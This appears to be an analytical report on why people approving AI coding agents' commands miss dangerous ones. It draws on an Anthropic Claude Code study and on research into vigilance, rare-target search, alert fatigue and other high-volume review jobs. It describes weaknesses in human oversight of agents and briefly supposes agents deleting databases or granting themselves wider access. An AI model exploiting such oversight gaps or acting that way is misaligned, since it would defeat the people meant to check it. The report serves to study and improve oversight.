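Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify replacing approval prompts with its own classifier, so it had an interest in showing that people did badly. An outside vendor recorded the approvals, which reduces this concern, but Anthropic chose what to test and what to report.

The testers were not working on their own code or on a real project. Developers who know that the environment is disposable have little reason to protect it, and might approve a command to delete files that they would refuse at work. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The study does not show which effect was larger. An experimenter could find out by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands in people's ordinary work, as the radiology researchers described below did with mammograms.

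Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study gives a rate for the group but not for individuals. Perhaps one tester in seven reads every prompt and the others read none, or perhaps every tester reads about one prompt in seven. Choosing reviewers well could greatly improve an organisation's oversight in the first case but not in the second.

The decline during sessions is less certain than the overall rate. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous command at random. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest, and they would have caught less at any point in the session. The late group was also fairly small. If no other group did better than the early one, the overall rate of 13.6 per cent means that the late group had at most about 300 testers, about 15 of whom blocked the command. Even with a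 group of that size, chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

The overall catch rate of 14 per cent is much more certain. With 1,053 testers, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, and the results would have to be very biased for the true rate to be good.

### What users approve in ordinary work

Anthropic's usage data are harder to interpret. The company says an approval rate as high as 97 per cent suggests many users are clicking by reflex, but also that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A perfectly attentive user would approve nearly everything too, so the approval rate alone cannot distinguish careful users from careless ones. Experimenters can make that distinction with the planted command because they know whether it should be approved.

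Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, 13 times the rate for prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. They probably do, but a user may also reject a sound plan because they would rather build the thing another way, whereas taste seldom affects a decision about whether to list the files in a folder. Mitchell and colleagues point to another possible reason, citing evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Someone who has studied and accepted a plan may regard the commands that follow as already approved, and would then miss a command that was never part of the plan.

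Many users have chosen to skip permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written at least one standing rule that lets shell commands run without asking. According to Anthropic, 5 per cent allow any shell command, and another 43 per cent allow a programming language such as Python to run freely, which permits nearly as much. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62 per cent of users had switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

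These users deliberately reduced their own load by checking less. Their choices also affect how to read the 13.6 per cent catch rate, which covers only people who were shown a prompt. If ordinary users resembled the testers and a quarter of sessions never showed a prompt, prompts would stop only about 10 per cent of dangerous commands across all sessions.

### Watching for a rare signal

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals, and psychologists have studied how attention declines during long watches ever since. Norman Mackworth (1948) had people watch a clock-like pointer that moved in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Their detection rate fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and the half-hour limit that Bainbridge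 applied to plant operators comes from work of this kind.

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review later research on the decline in detections. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay special attention made no difference. In another early experiment they describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced both the fall in detections and the slowing of responses.

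Researchers in this field have long argued about what declines when people miss more targets. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to describe such judgements, assumes that every item gives the observer some impression of danger and that harmless items sometimes give a stronger impression than harmful ones. The observer reports a target when the impression exceeds a criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions from targets and from harmless items, measured in standard deviations. People can miss more targets because their sensitivity has fallen, so that the two kinds of item look more alike. They can also miss more because their criterion has risen, which makes them more reluctant to report anything, so false alarms fall along with detections.

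The same question arises about the fall from 17 per cent to 5 per cent in Anthropic's study. Suppose the testers refused 3 per cent of harmless prompts early in a session, a figure taken from ordinary use.

| | Harmless prompts refused | Dangerous prompts refused | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 3% | 17% | 0.93 |
| Late, if only the criterion changed | 0.5% | 5% | 0.93 |
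| Late, if sensitivity fell and refusals of harmless prompts did not | 3% | 5% | 0.24 |

If only the criterion changed, the testers could still tell dangerous commands from safe ones as well as before but had become less willing to refuse. A warning that made them more suspicious would recover the lost detections but also cause more needless refusals. If sensitivity fell, the same warning would produce mostly needless refusals, and the testers would need a rest or a clearer display of what the command does. Anthropic reports only how often people refused the dangerous commands, so readers cannot tell which explanation is correct. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) makes this criticism of vigilance research in general, where many experimenters have relied on the detection rate alone.

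Experimenters who measured both rates disagreed from the start. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that the criterion grew stricter during a watch while sensitivity held steady, although detections had not fallen in their own experiment. In the same year Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a clock hand that paused briefly, found that sensitivity clearly fell. In the late 1970s Parasuraman proposed reconciling such results by noting that sensitivity fell only in experiments where items arrived quickly, at least one every two and a half seconds, and the observer had to compare each item with a standard held in memory. The criterion became stricter in slower tasks too.

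See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 conditions from 42 experiments and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority, including slow tasks. The average loss was 0.71 on a standardised scale, which is fairly large. Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this apparent loss came from the way sensitivity was measured. When people almost never raise a false alarm, the false-alarm rate has no room to fall, so a stricter criterion reduces only the detections, which looks like lost sensitivity. They asked people to spot words for four-legged animals, and for one group they mixed in some words for other creatures, which attracted more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to decline when it was calculated from all the words, but only the criterion had changed when the calculation was limited to the targets and the similar creatures.

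Klein and Feltmate accept the warning about false alarms but think that dismissing every loss of sensitivity goes too far. They also stress that people may sometimes stop paying attention altogether. Someone who is daydreaming neither reports targets nor raises false alarms, so a researcher who averages over the whole session can mistake these lapses for a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity or both. When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that allows for lapses, they found evidence for lapses in place of the earlier evidence for a loss of sensitivity.

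Approval prompts usually arrive more than two and a half seconds apart, so on Parasuraman's account a change in criterion is more likely than a loss of sensitivity. But the comparison with a radar watch is loose, because an agent that needs approval waits until the person presses something. An inattentive radar operator misses a signal by doing nothing, while a person approving commands can let a dangerous one through only by pressing the wrong button.

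A laboratory exercise, the Sustained Attention to Response Task, is closer in this respect. People see a stream of digits and press a key for every one except, say, 3. Most errors are presses that people should have withheld. Errors are more common among people with brain injuries, and they correlate with how often people report everyday slips of attention. A 3 is easy to tell from an 8, and some researchers conclude that the task is too easy to measure vigilance at all. That ease makes the task relevant to a tester who approves a "clearly dangerous" command, because it shows that habit can cause errors even when the item is easy to recognise. However, the digits arrive at a fixed pace, whereas a person can take as long as they like over a prompt.

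One explanation of the vigilance decrement is that people's expectations change, not that they get tired. They begin a session expecting more targets than there are, and report fewer as they learn that targets are rare. Klein and Feltmate describe a reanalysis of 30 published experiments that supports this as a major cause of the stricter criterion people come to use for reporting a target. The explanation would also apply to prompts, since a tester who has seen 50 harmless ones in a row has good reason to expect another. An experimenter could test this by showing some people a few dangerous commands early in the session. If tiredness is the cause, their performance should decline as much as everyone else's.

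### When the thing to find is rare

People miss rare targets even when they can look for as long as they want. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search displays for targets that were either common or rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that they missed 7 per cent of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Researchers call this the prevalence effect. It is distinct from the vigilance decrement, which is a decline in performance between the beginning and the end of a session.

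Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect among specialists at work. They took 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious names and patient numbers, and added them to the normal workload of a hospital breast-screening service over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3 per cent to about 1 per cent. Fourteen radiologists read the added cases, about eight each on average, and none reported noticing that these were not real patients. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, so half the cases they saw there had cancer.

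The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all fifteen were visible enough for a specialist to find. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic, at 20 per cent against 27, as would be expected if radiologists there needed stronger evidence before reporting a cancer, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

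A stricter criterion may not fully explain the extra misses. On the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a stricter criterion that cut false alarms from 27 per cent to 20 would raise misses from 12 per cent to about 17. Radiologists in the clinic missed 30 per cent, which suggests that they were also worse at telling cancers from normal cases there, though with only 50 cancers this is uncertain. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic differed from the laboratory in more than the frequency of cancer. They say they could not avoid this, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer, and reading thousands of normal cases in a laboratory would take too long. They doubt that motivation was the cause of the extra misses, since people should try harder when they believe that a patient's health is at stake.

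An item can also be rare because it is an unusual example of a common problem. Researchers analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden objects in X-rayed bags. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that 30 of the 78 forbidden objects each appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players spotted these 27 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for objects that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, the journal article on the same data, describes a logarithmic relationship between frequency and detection, in which each tenfold drop in frequency lowers the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. Half of all the bags contained a forbidden object. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress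 (2013) that general inattention therefore could not explain the result.

| Study | Misses when targets were common | Misses when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, laboratory displays | 7% (half of displays) | 30% (1 in 100) |
| Evans and colleagues, mammograms | 12% (half of cases) | 30% (about 1 in 100) |
| Airport Scanner, single types of object | 8% (more than 1 in 100) | 73% (fewer than 1 in 650) |

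The game result may matter most for agents. An agent can do harm in many ways, such as deleting a database, publishing a password or granting itself wider access, and each may be extremely rare even where agents make mistakes every day. A reviewer who reliably stops deletions may therefore often miss a type of mistake they have hardly ever seen. However, players of a phone game are not professional screeners, and they lose very little when they miss a stick of dynamite.

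Anthropic's testers missed 86 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. Yet a tester who answered 50 prompts saw one dangerous command, a higher rate than that of cancer among the radiologists' cases. The low expectation of danger probably contributed to the testers' misses, but something else must have too. The radiologists were there to find cancer, whereas the testers had a coding task to do and the prompts interrupted it.

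Researchers have had trouble getting rid of the prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts that failed. Using an eye tracker to show people which parts of a display they had not looked at did not help, and neither did making them wait before they answered. The second result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve approvals by disabling the button for a few seconds. Recording people on video improved their detection in general, but the gap between common and rare targets remained. Asking a second person to search gave mixed results. Asking people to choose the item that looked most like the target did eliminate the effect, but this produces a false alarm on every display that has no target. When researchers then asked people to decide whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect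 returned.

Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among slightly distorted Ls, with a T in 10 per cent of displays. In some blocks the experimenters added 50 displays with feedback. After each one, the computer told the students whether there had been a T and, if so, circled it. In these blocks the students found more of the real targets, for which they received no feedback, and raised hardly any more false alarms. This worked about equally well whether the extra displays came together in the middle or were scattered throughout.

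Further experiments suggest that planted targets help by making that particular target feel more common. When people searched for two different letters, the planted targets helped mostly with the letter that the experimenters planted more often. Eye tracking showed that people looked more readily at items that resembled the planted target, but did not inspect more items. Feedback was not the main cause.

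This complicates the advice of Reid and colleagues to measure oversight by planting errors among the real items. Frequent planting should make reviewers better at catching errors like the planted ones, so the measured catch rate will overstate how well they catch other kinds. If an organisation plants only faulty deletions, for example, the rate will not show how well its reviewers catch other errors.

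*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches by 60 people from the general population, with targets in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays. It traced the missed rare targets mainly to mind wandering. In another laboratory experiment, people who could correct their last response caught many of their own mistakes, so some misses may be hasty key presses by people who had noticed the target. An "undo" button could let people correct those misses if the agent had not yet carried out the command.

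*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that the size of the effect depends partly on how much people care about the task and how well they think they are doing. This strengthens the doubt about testers who had no stake in the code. But motivation seems unlikely to close the gap entirely, given how many cancers the radiologists missed when they believed the patients were real.

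### Attention divided between tasks

In research on automation, complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and concluded that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In the usual vigilance experiment, by contrast, the observer has only one task and little to do.

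On this account, a person neglects the automated system because attention is limited and the other task needs it more. This can be a sensible choice until the agent makes a serious mistake. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the drone operators who became absorbed in their schedules behaved this way.

People who use a coding agent nearly always have another task too. Mitchell and colleagues argue that each decision is demanding even without a second task, because the person has to remember the agent's plan, know what it has already done and anticipate what the next step might break. They add that people who are already thinking quickly and by habit do not easily switch to slow, careful reasoning in the middle of a task.

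Testers who had answered few prompts still had a high miss rate, which is consistent with divided attention because that does not need time to build up. Anthropic's experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because all the testers were working on a task when the dangerous command appeared. A fair test would show the same commands to two groups, one busy coding and one only judging commands. If the second group caught most of the dangerous ones, an organisation could improve its oversight by making approval a separate person's job. If that group also missed most of them, it would be more likely that people expect every command to be safe, or that the commands are hard to judge.

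### False alarms

An approval prompt for a harmless action resembles a false alarm, and experimenters have measured how false alarms affect people who are busy with something else. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave 32 students two tasks of equal priority. The students had to keep a drifting target in place with a joystick while reading a gauge, and press a key if its value left a safe range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The gauge task was deliberately hard. After some practice, there were 80 trials of 30 seconds each, half of which included a failure.

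Some students had an automated aid that spoke when it detected a failure. The aid was right in either all trials or only 60 per cent of them, and the experimenters told the students which kind of mistake an imperfect aid would make.

| Aid | Failures announced (of 40) | False alarms (in 40 normal trials) | Students' sensitivity (d′) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
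| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Misses failures | 8 | 0 | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |
| Raises false alarms | 40 | 32 | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |

The aid that raised false alarms also signalled every real failure, but students who used it were less accurate than students with no aid and took more than twice as long to respond. They agreed with 93 per cent of the true alarms and 35 per cent of the false ones, so they were not ignoring them. The delay suggests that they checked the gauge themselves each time.

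Their joystick work also suffered, even in trials where nothing was wrong and the aid gave no alarm. That is odd, because this aid never missed a failure, so they could have safely ignored the gauge until the alarm came. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to distrust the aid in general, without distinguishing the kind of mistake it makes from the kind it doesn't. The aid that missed failures did less harm, since students still responded promptly to its alarms. Other experimenters have found that misses can also make people less willing to act on an alarm, so the effects of the two kinds of error may be less distinct than this experiment suggests. Each group had only about eight students, so the exact figures are uncertain.

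The result implies that needless prompts can harm both a developer's checking and the work that the prompts interrupt. But the students' situation was much more favourable than a developer's. Their false-alarm-prone aid was right in 40 of its 72 alarms (56 per cent), so an alarm was always worth checking. Claude Code's users refuse only 3 per cent of prompts, and the share that is dangerous is presumably far lower. Experiments by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton in the 1990s suggest that people may stop responding to unreliable alarms. The students could also check an alarm in a second or two by reading one gauge. To check what a command will do, a developer may have to open several files and work out which ones matter, and approving the command is the quickest way back to their own work.

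## Records from hospitals, security teams and other high-volume review jobs

Doctors, computer-security analysts, patent examiners and air traffic controllers were reviewing long streams of alerts or cases years before anyone had to approve an agent's commands. Their employers kept records, so researchers can study what people did in their ordinary jobs, when mistakes had real consequences. But nobody assigned the workloads at random, so the reason some people had more to check than others may also explain differences in how well they did it.

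### Drug alerts and the override rate

Electronic prescribing software can warn a doctor that a drug interacts badly with another one or that the patient is allergic to it. The doctor can accept the alert or override it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts. Many people in medicine blame alert fatigue for these rates.

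Many alerts are irrelevant, and overriding those is the right decision. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2 per cent of those they reviewed. One combination of blood-thinning drugs set off half of the alerts. The software also ignored patient data, such as heart-rhythm measurements, that would have ruled out some alerts.

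Physicians sometimes override an alert they agree with. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2 per cent of 7,098 alerts. The most common reason they gave was "will monitor as recommended" (33 per cent), followed by a promise to adjust the dose as recommended (27 per cent). In about 60 per cent of overrides, then, the physician claimed to be following the advice, though the stated reasons don't show whether all of them did the monitoring.

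*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports less reassuring results from primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Providers accepted 40 per cent of the remaining 24,849 alerts. Researchers examined eight overrides from each of the 62 providers with the highest override rates, and judged 68 per cent of the 496 appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

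The practices with the lower override rate had the larger share of questionable overrides, 32 per cent against 3 per cent at the teaching hospital. The comparison is rough, because the reviewers applied different standards and the 62 providers were the ones who overrode most. But it shows that an override rate can be a poor guide to the quality of the decisions behind it. The 97 per cent approval rate for Claude Code's prompts is ambiguous for the same reason.

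### Repetition, workload and habituation

Ancker and colleagues investigated two possible explanations for alert fatigue. The first was overload, in which clinicians receive so much information, much of it useless, that they cannot pick out what matters. The second was desensitisation, in which people respond less and less to a particular alert the longer they have been seeing it. Overloaded clinicians need fewer useless alerts, while desensitised ones might respond to the same alert if it were redesigned.

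The study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Their software showed them about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders, which suggested things like a vaccination or a blood test. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19 per cent of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of the drug alerts. That rate could hardly fall further, so the results for reminders are clearer.

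| Difference between clinicians | Change in the likelihood of accepting a reminder |
|---|---|
| 100 more visits a year | No detectable change |
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Five percentage points more repeats (same reminder, same patient, same year) | 10% lower |

The clinicians with more visits were no more likely to dismiss reminders, which counts against the idea that volume of work alone wears people down. But annual totals would not show whether someone did worse at the end of a long afternoon, so the result does not contradict the decline within sessions that Anthropic reported.

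Extra reminders might lower the acceptance rate for reasons that have little to do with attention. If a doctor has time to act on only a fixed number of reminders per visit, going from three reminders to four would cut the acceptance rate by 25 per cent, close to the 30 per cent that Ancker and colleagues found. In that case the doctor may be reading every reminder and choosing the most important.

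The link between repeated reminders and low acceptance also has more than one possible explanation. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time had an 88 per cent chance of overriding the next one for the same patient, compared with 52 per cent for those who had accepted it. A clinician who has already decided that a patient does not need a test has good reason to dismiss the second reminder. Reminders may also keep appearing because nobody acts on them, so low acceptance could cause repetition as well as result from it.

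The researchers followed six newly introduced reminders and found no sign of desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, and this could be because more patients would have had the vaccine elsewhere later in the season. The test was small, and the clinicians were already used to thousands of other reminders. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 per cent to 35 per cent over 36 weeks, so desensitisation seems to happen in some places.

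*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, and 30 of those studies reported mainly negative effects. Nurses sometimes ignored alarms, including ones that could signal a deteriorating patient, and in some hospitals staff deliberately switched alarms off. People can also stop relying on alerts without feeling tired of them, which a survey that asked only about fatigue would miss. A participant quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that the alerts in the hospital's records system were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved".

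### Missed test results

Unlike overriding an alert, missing a test result doesn't require a decision, because a clinician may never get to it. Singh and colleagues (2013) surveyed nearly 2,600 primary care providers in the United States about the notifications in their electronic records. According to *The Impact of Visualization Dashboards on Quality of Care and Clinician Satisfaction*, 87 per cent considered the number excessive and 70 per cent said they received more than they could effectively manage. Thirty per cent said they had personally missed results in a way that delayed a patient's care. These figures are self-reported, and on their own they do not establish that the providers with the most notifications missed the most results.

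*Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* draws on formal inquiries into delayed diagnoses in the US Veterans Affairs health system. One clinician who received more than 100 notifications a day missed test results, which the inquiry linked to fatigue. Another, covering for an absent colleague, received more than 200 in one day and missed an abnormal result. A third, working through several results at once, overlooked a positive stool test and so did not order the follow-up colonoscopy.

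These cases combine a heavy workload, a cursory check and harm to a patient, which is rare in this literature. But investigators open an inquiry because something has gone wrong, so the cases leave out clinicians who handled 200 notifications and missed nothing. Some of the failures also had nothing to do with attention. In one, biopsy results went only to a clinician who was on maternity leave.

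### Security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Detection software raises an alert when activity matches one of its rules, and analysts decide which alerts to investigate. The analysts' job is perhaps the closest existing one to supervising agents, since they judge a stream of machine actions that are nearly all harmless.

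In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from the nine-member centre that protects a supercomputing facility at the University of Illinois. Until August 2020, the software raised about 135,000 alerts a day. From December 2020 to July 2022, the number was about 25,000 a day. An automatic system blocked the sources of many alerts during that period, but about 13,800 a day were still left for people.

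| Reason for the alert, December 2020 to July 2022 | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attempted attack that failed | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has an acceptable explanation. For example, the software may correctly report weak encryption on a machine that the organisation is about to retire. A more accurate detector would still raise these alerts, because they match the rule and the software lacks the context that makes the activity acceptable.

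If all nine members had spent eight hours every day on alerts, they would have had 19 seconds for each of the 13,800. *SherAgent* (2026), which describes a different centre, reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. At 15 minutes each, nine people could investigate 288 a day, or about 2 per cent. Most alerts need much less time, but the analysts must have dismissed the great majority in bulk or left them unread.

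Alert volumes are high elsewhere too. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,060 alerts in one week at a company, including some from a simulated attack. They came from only six rules in one of the company's several detection tools. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research that attributes much of analysts' unnecessary work to rules that aren't specific enough.

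A break-in at the supercomputing facility in November 2021 shows how alerts can be missed. An attacker got into a database server through an account with no password, and no alert went off. Two minutes later, at 3:44 in the morning, the attacker began using the server to scan other machines, and the software raised the first of 1,101 alerts. An analyst noticed at 7:11 and cut the server off. The same attacker had scanned the network on five days about a month earlier, and each scan had raised an alert that led to nothing.

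This attack apparently accounts for nearly all of the 1,114 alerts that Yang and colleagues tied to successful attacks in the later period. The number of alerts is therefore a poor measure of how many chances analysts had to catch an intruder. The delay may also have more to do with the time of day than with fatigue. Over two decades of incidents, attacks began more often outside working hours, but the centre discovered most of them during the working day, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning. Even the most careful reading of the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022.

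Alert counts don't measure how closely analysts examine the alerts they open. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, recorded five junior analysts thinking aloud while they investigated alerts at a commercial security operations centre. The researchers replayed ten attacks into the monitoring system and mixed the resulting alerts with ordinary ones. Each analyst investigated 80 alerts.

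The analysts took a median of eight steps when an alert came from a real attack, twice as many as for a harmless one. They looked for evidence about the attack or the attacker in 89 per cent of the investigations of real attacks and 54 per cent of the others. They often dismissed an alert as soon as they saw a sign that an attack had failed, such as a "page not found" response. This seems a sensible use of limited time, but the analysts checked for related alerts in only about half of their investigations, whether or not the attack was real. They also often relied on memory of what a rule usually meant, which could help an intruder whose actions resemble a familiar false alarm.

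These analysts were interns with about three months' experience, and they knew researchers were recording them. The step counts measure how deeply the analysts checked, not whether they reached the right answer.

Researchers in this field define alert fatigue in different ways. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines it partly by the share of alerts that nobody makes a decision on. Under that definition, a centre can have alert fatigue even when its analysts are rested and careful, because there are too few of them. Hiring more analysts would solve that problem, but it might not help analysts who have learned to expect false alarms. The alert records from Illinois are strong evidence that the load was excessive, but they only weakly support the idea that it made each check worse.

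### When the time for each case changes

A badly designed alert system tends to produce many alerts, including ones that doctors are right to ignore. Hospitals with more alerts may therefore have more overrides even if the number of alerts doesn't affect doctors' attention. To find out how pressure affects checking, researchers need cases in which the pressure changed for reasons unrelated to the items being checked.

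In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners at the US patent office through a series of promotions. The office expects senior examiners to work faster, and each promotion cuts the allotted hours by roughly 10 to 15 per cent, according to Wasserman's *Responses to Questions for the Record* to the US Senate. An examination takes 19 hours on average, so one promotion removes two or three hours, and five would leave an examiner with about half the original time.

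After promotions, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. An examiner's promotion does not make an application more deserving, and because the comparison follows the same examiners over time, differences between lenient and strict examiners cannot explain the result.

The likely reason is that the law presumes a newly filed application meets the requirements. To reject it, the examiner has to search for earlier inventions and build a case, which takes time. Frakes and Wasserman explain that an examiner who is short of time may therefore do a limited review and approve an application that should have been rejected.

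However, promoted examiners also have more experience, which might lead them to grant more patents for good reasons, such as being better at helping applicants correct their claims. Experience builds up gradually, but promotion cuts the allotted time at once, so a sudden rise in grants at promotion suggests that the cut in time is the cause. Frakes and Wasserman caution that the two effects are very hard to separate, especially in the lower grades, where examiners do not stay long. And extra grants are mistakes only if an examiner with more time would have been right to refuse them.

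In *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, Kc and Terwiesch (2009) used changes in workload at a large US teaching hospital to study two services. Their data covered about 17,000 trips by porters moving patients around the building and 2,740 patients treated by a heart and chest surgery unit.

Staff in both services worked faster when they were busy. For porters, a 20 per cent rise in load cut about half a minute from a 13-minute trip. In the surgery unit, a 10 per cent rise shortened the average stay of 13 days by about two days, although another estimate in the same paper puts the reduction at 0.7 days. But porters slowed down after about four hours of unusually heavy work, and patients who entered the surgery unit after an unusually busy week stayed longer.

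On average, 6.8 per cent of the surgery unit's patients died in hospital. When the unit had been running ten percentage points above its usual load for the week before a patient arrived, that patient's risk of dying there was about 2.2 percentage points higher, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 4 points. How busy the unit was during the patient's own stay had no detectable effect on deaths in hospital. But busy periods led to earlier discharges, and each day of early discharge went with 14 per cent higher odds of dying in the following month. Fewer than 1 per cent of patients died in that month, so this amounts to less than one extra death per 1,000 patients.

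The harm in hospital was therefore associated with sustained pressure rather than a momentary rush, as we would expect if fatigue were the cause. Kc and Terwiesch did not measure fatigue directly. Another possible explanation is that a full unit turns away milder cases, so the patients it admits are sicker. They adjusted for this using a standard heart-surgery risk score and details of each patient's condition, but such adjustments can miss things a surgeon would notice.

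*Past the Point of Speeding Up* finds that hospital stays shorten as occupancy rises, up to a point, then lengthen once staff can no longer compensate by working harder. Simple queueing models miss this because they give a reviewer one fixed speed. If reviewers of agents' work behave like these hospital staff, a manager who measures their capacity during a busy afternoon will overestimate what they can sustain for a month.

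### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. Investigators had partly blamed some collisions on a "cry wolf" effect, in which false alerts teach people to ignore true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues tested this in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), using radar data on 495 alerts from US centres that handle aircraft between airports. Forty-five per cent of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28 to 58 per cent.

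Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. They had often already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. A companion paper on five centres, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), also found no link between the rate of false alerts and aircraft coming too close together.

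*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a report for the US aviation regulator, found the same behaviour in a study of 607 conflict alerts. Controllers did not respond to 62 per cent of the alerts for aircraft flying between airports, and none of these cases led to an operational error. When controllers did act on a conflict, they had done so before the alert 67 per cent of the time. The report classes 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts as a nuisance, much higher than 45 per cent because it includes valid alerts that gave the controller no new information. It warns that so many nuisance alerts may desensitise controllers, but it did not measure this.

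The proportion of false alerts cannot be the whole explanation. False alarms were about as common in Dixon and colleagues' laboratory experiment as in the radar data, and the students did respond more slowly. But the students were also doing a joystick task. A controller's main task is to watch for the danger that the alert describes, so the alert usually confirms something the controller has already seen. Controllers can also judge the alert from the radar screen in front of them, and they know that the people on two aircraft may depend on it.

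The finding is limited because radar data from a handful of centres may not contain enough dangerous moments to reveal a small rise in missed alerts. Controllers also relied more on the software when a conflict was hard to picture. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of airspace over West Africa, suggests that a cry-wolf effect might still arise where false conflict alerts are frequent and sound the same as other alarms.

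### What carries over to agents

Someone who approves an agent's commands usually has other work to do and may see none of the agent's activity until a prompt appears, so they are in a worse position than the controllers. The controllers' record is therefore weak evidence that approval prompts will work well. It better supports making supervision somebody's main job and showing that person what the agents are doing between requests.

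Approvals also differ from drug alerts in who chose the action. A doctor who overrides an alert is defending their own prescription, often with knowledge of the patient that the software lacks. Someone who approves an agent's command did not write it and may not know the reason for it, so they have less private knowledge than the doctor to justify the decision.

The findings on repetition probably apply to routine prompts, since a user has little reason to read an agent's twentieth request to run the same test. But unlike repeated vaccination reminders for the same patient, two commands can look almost identical and differ in the one folder name that matters.

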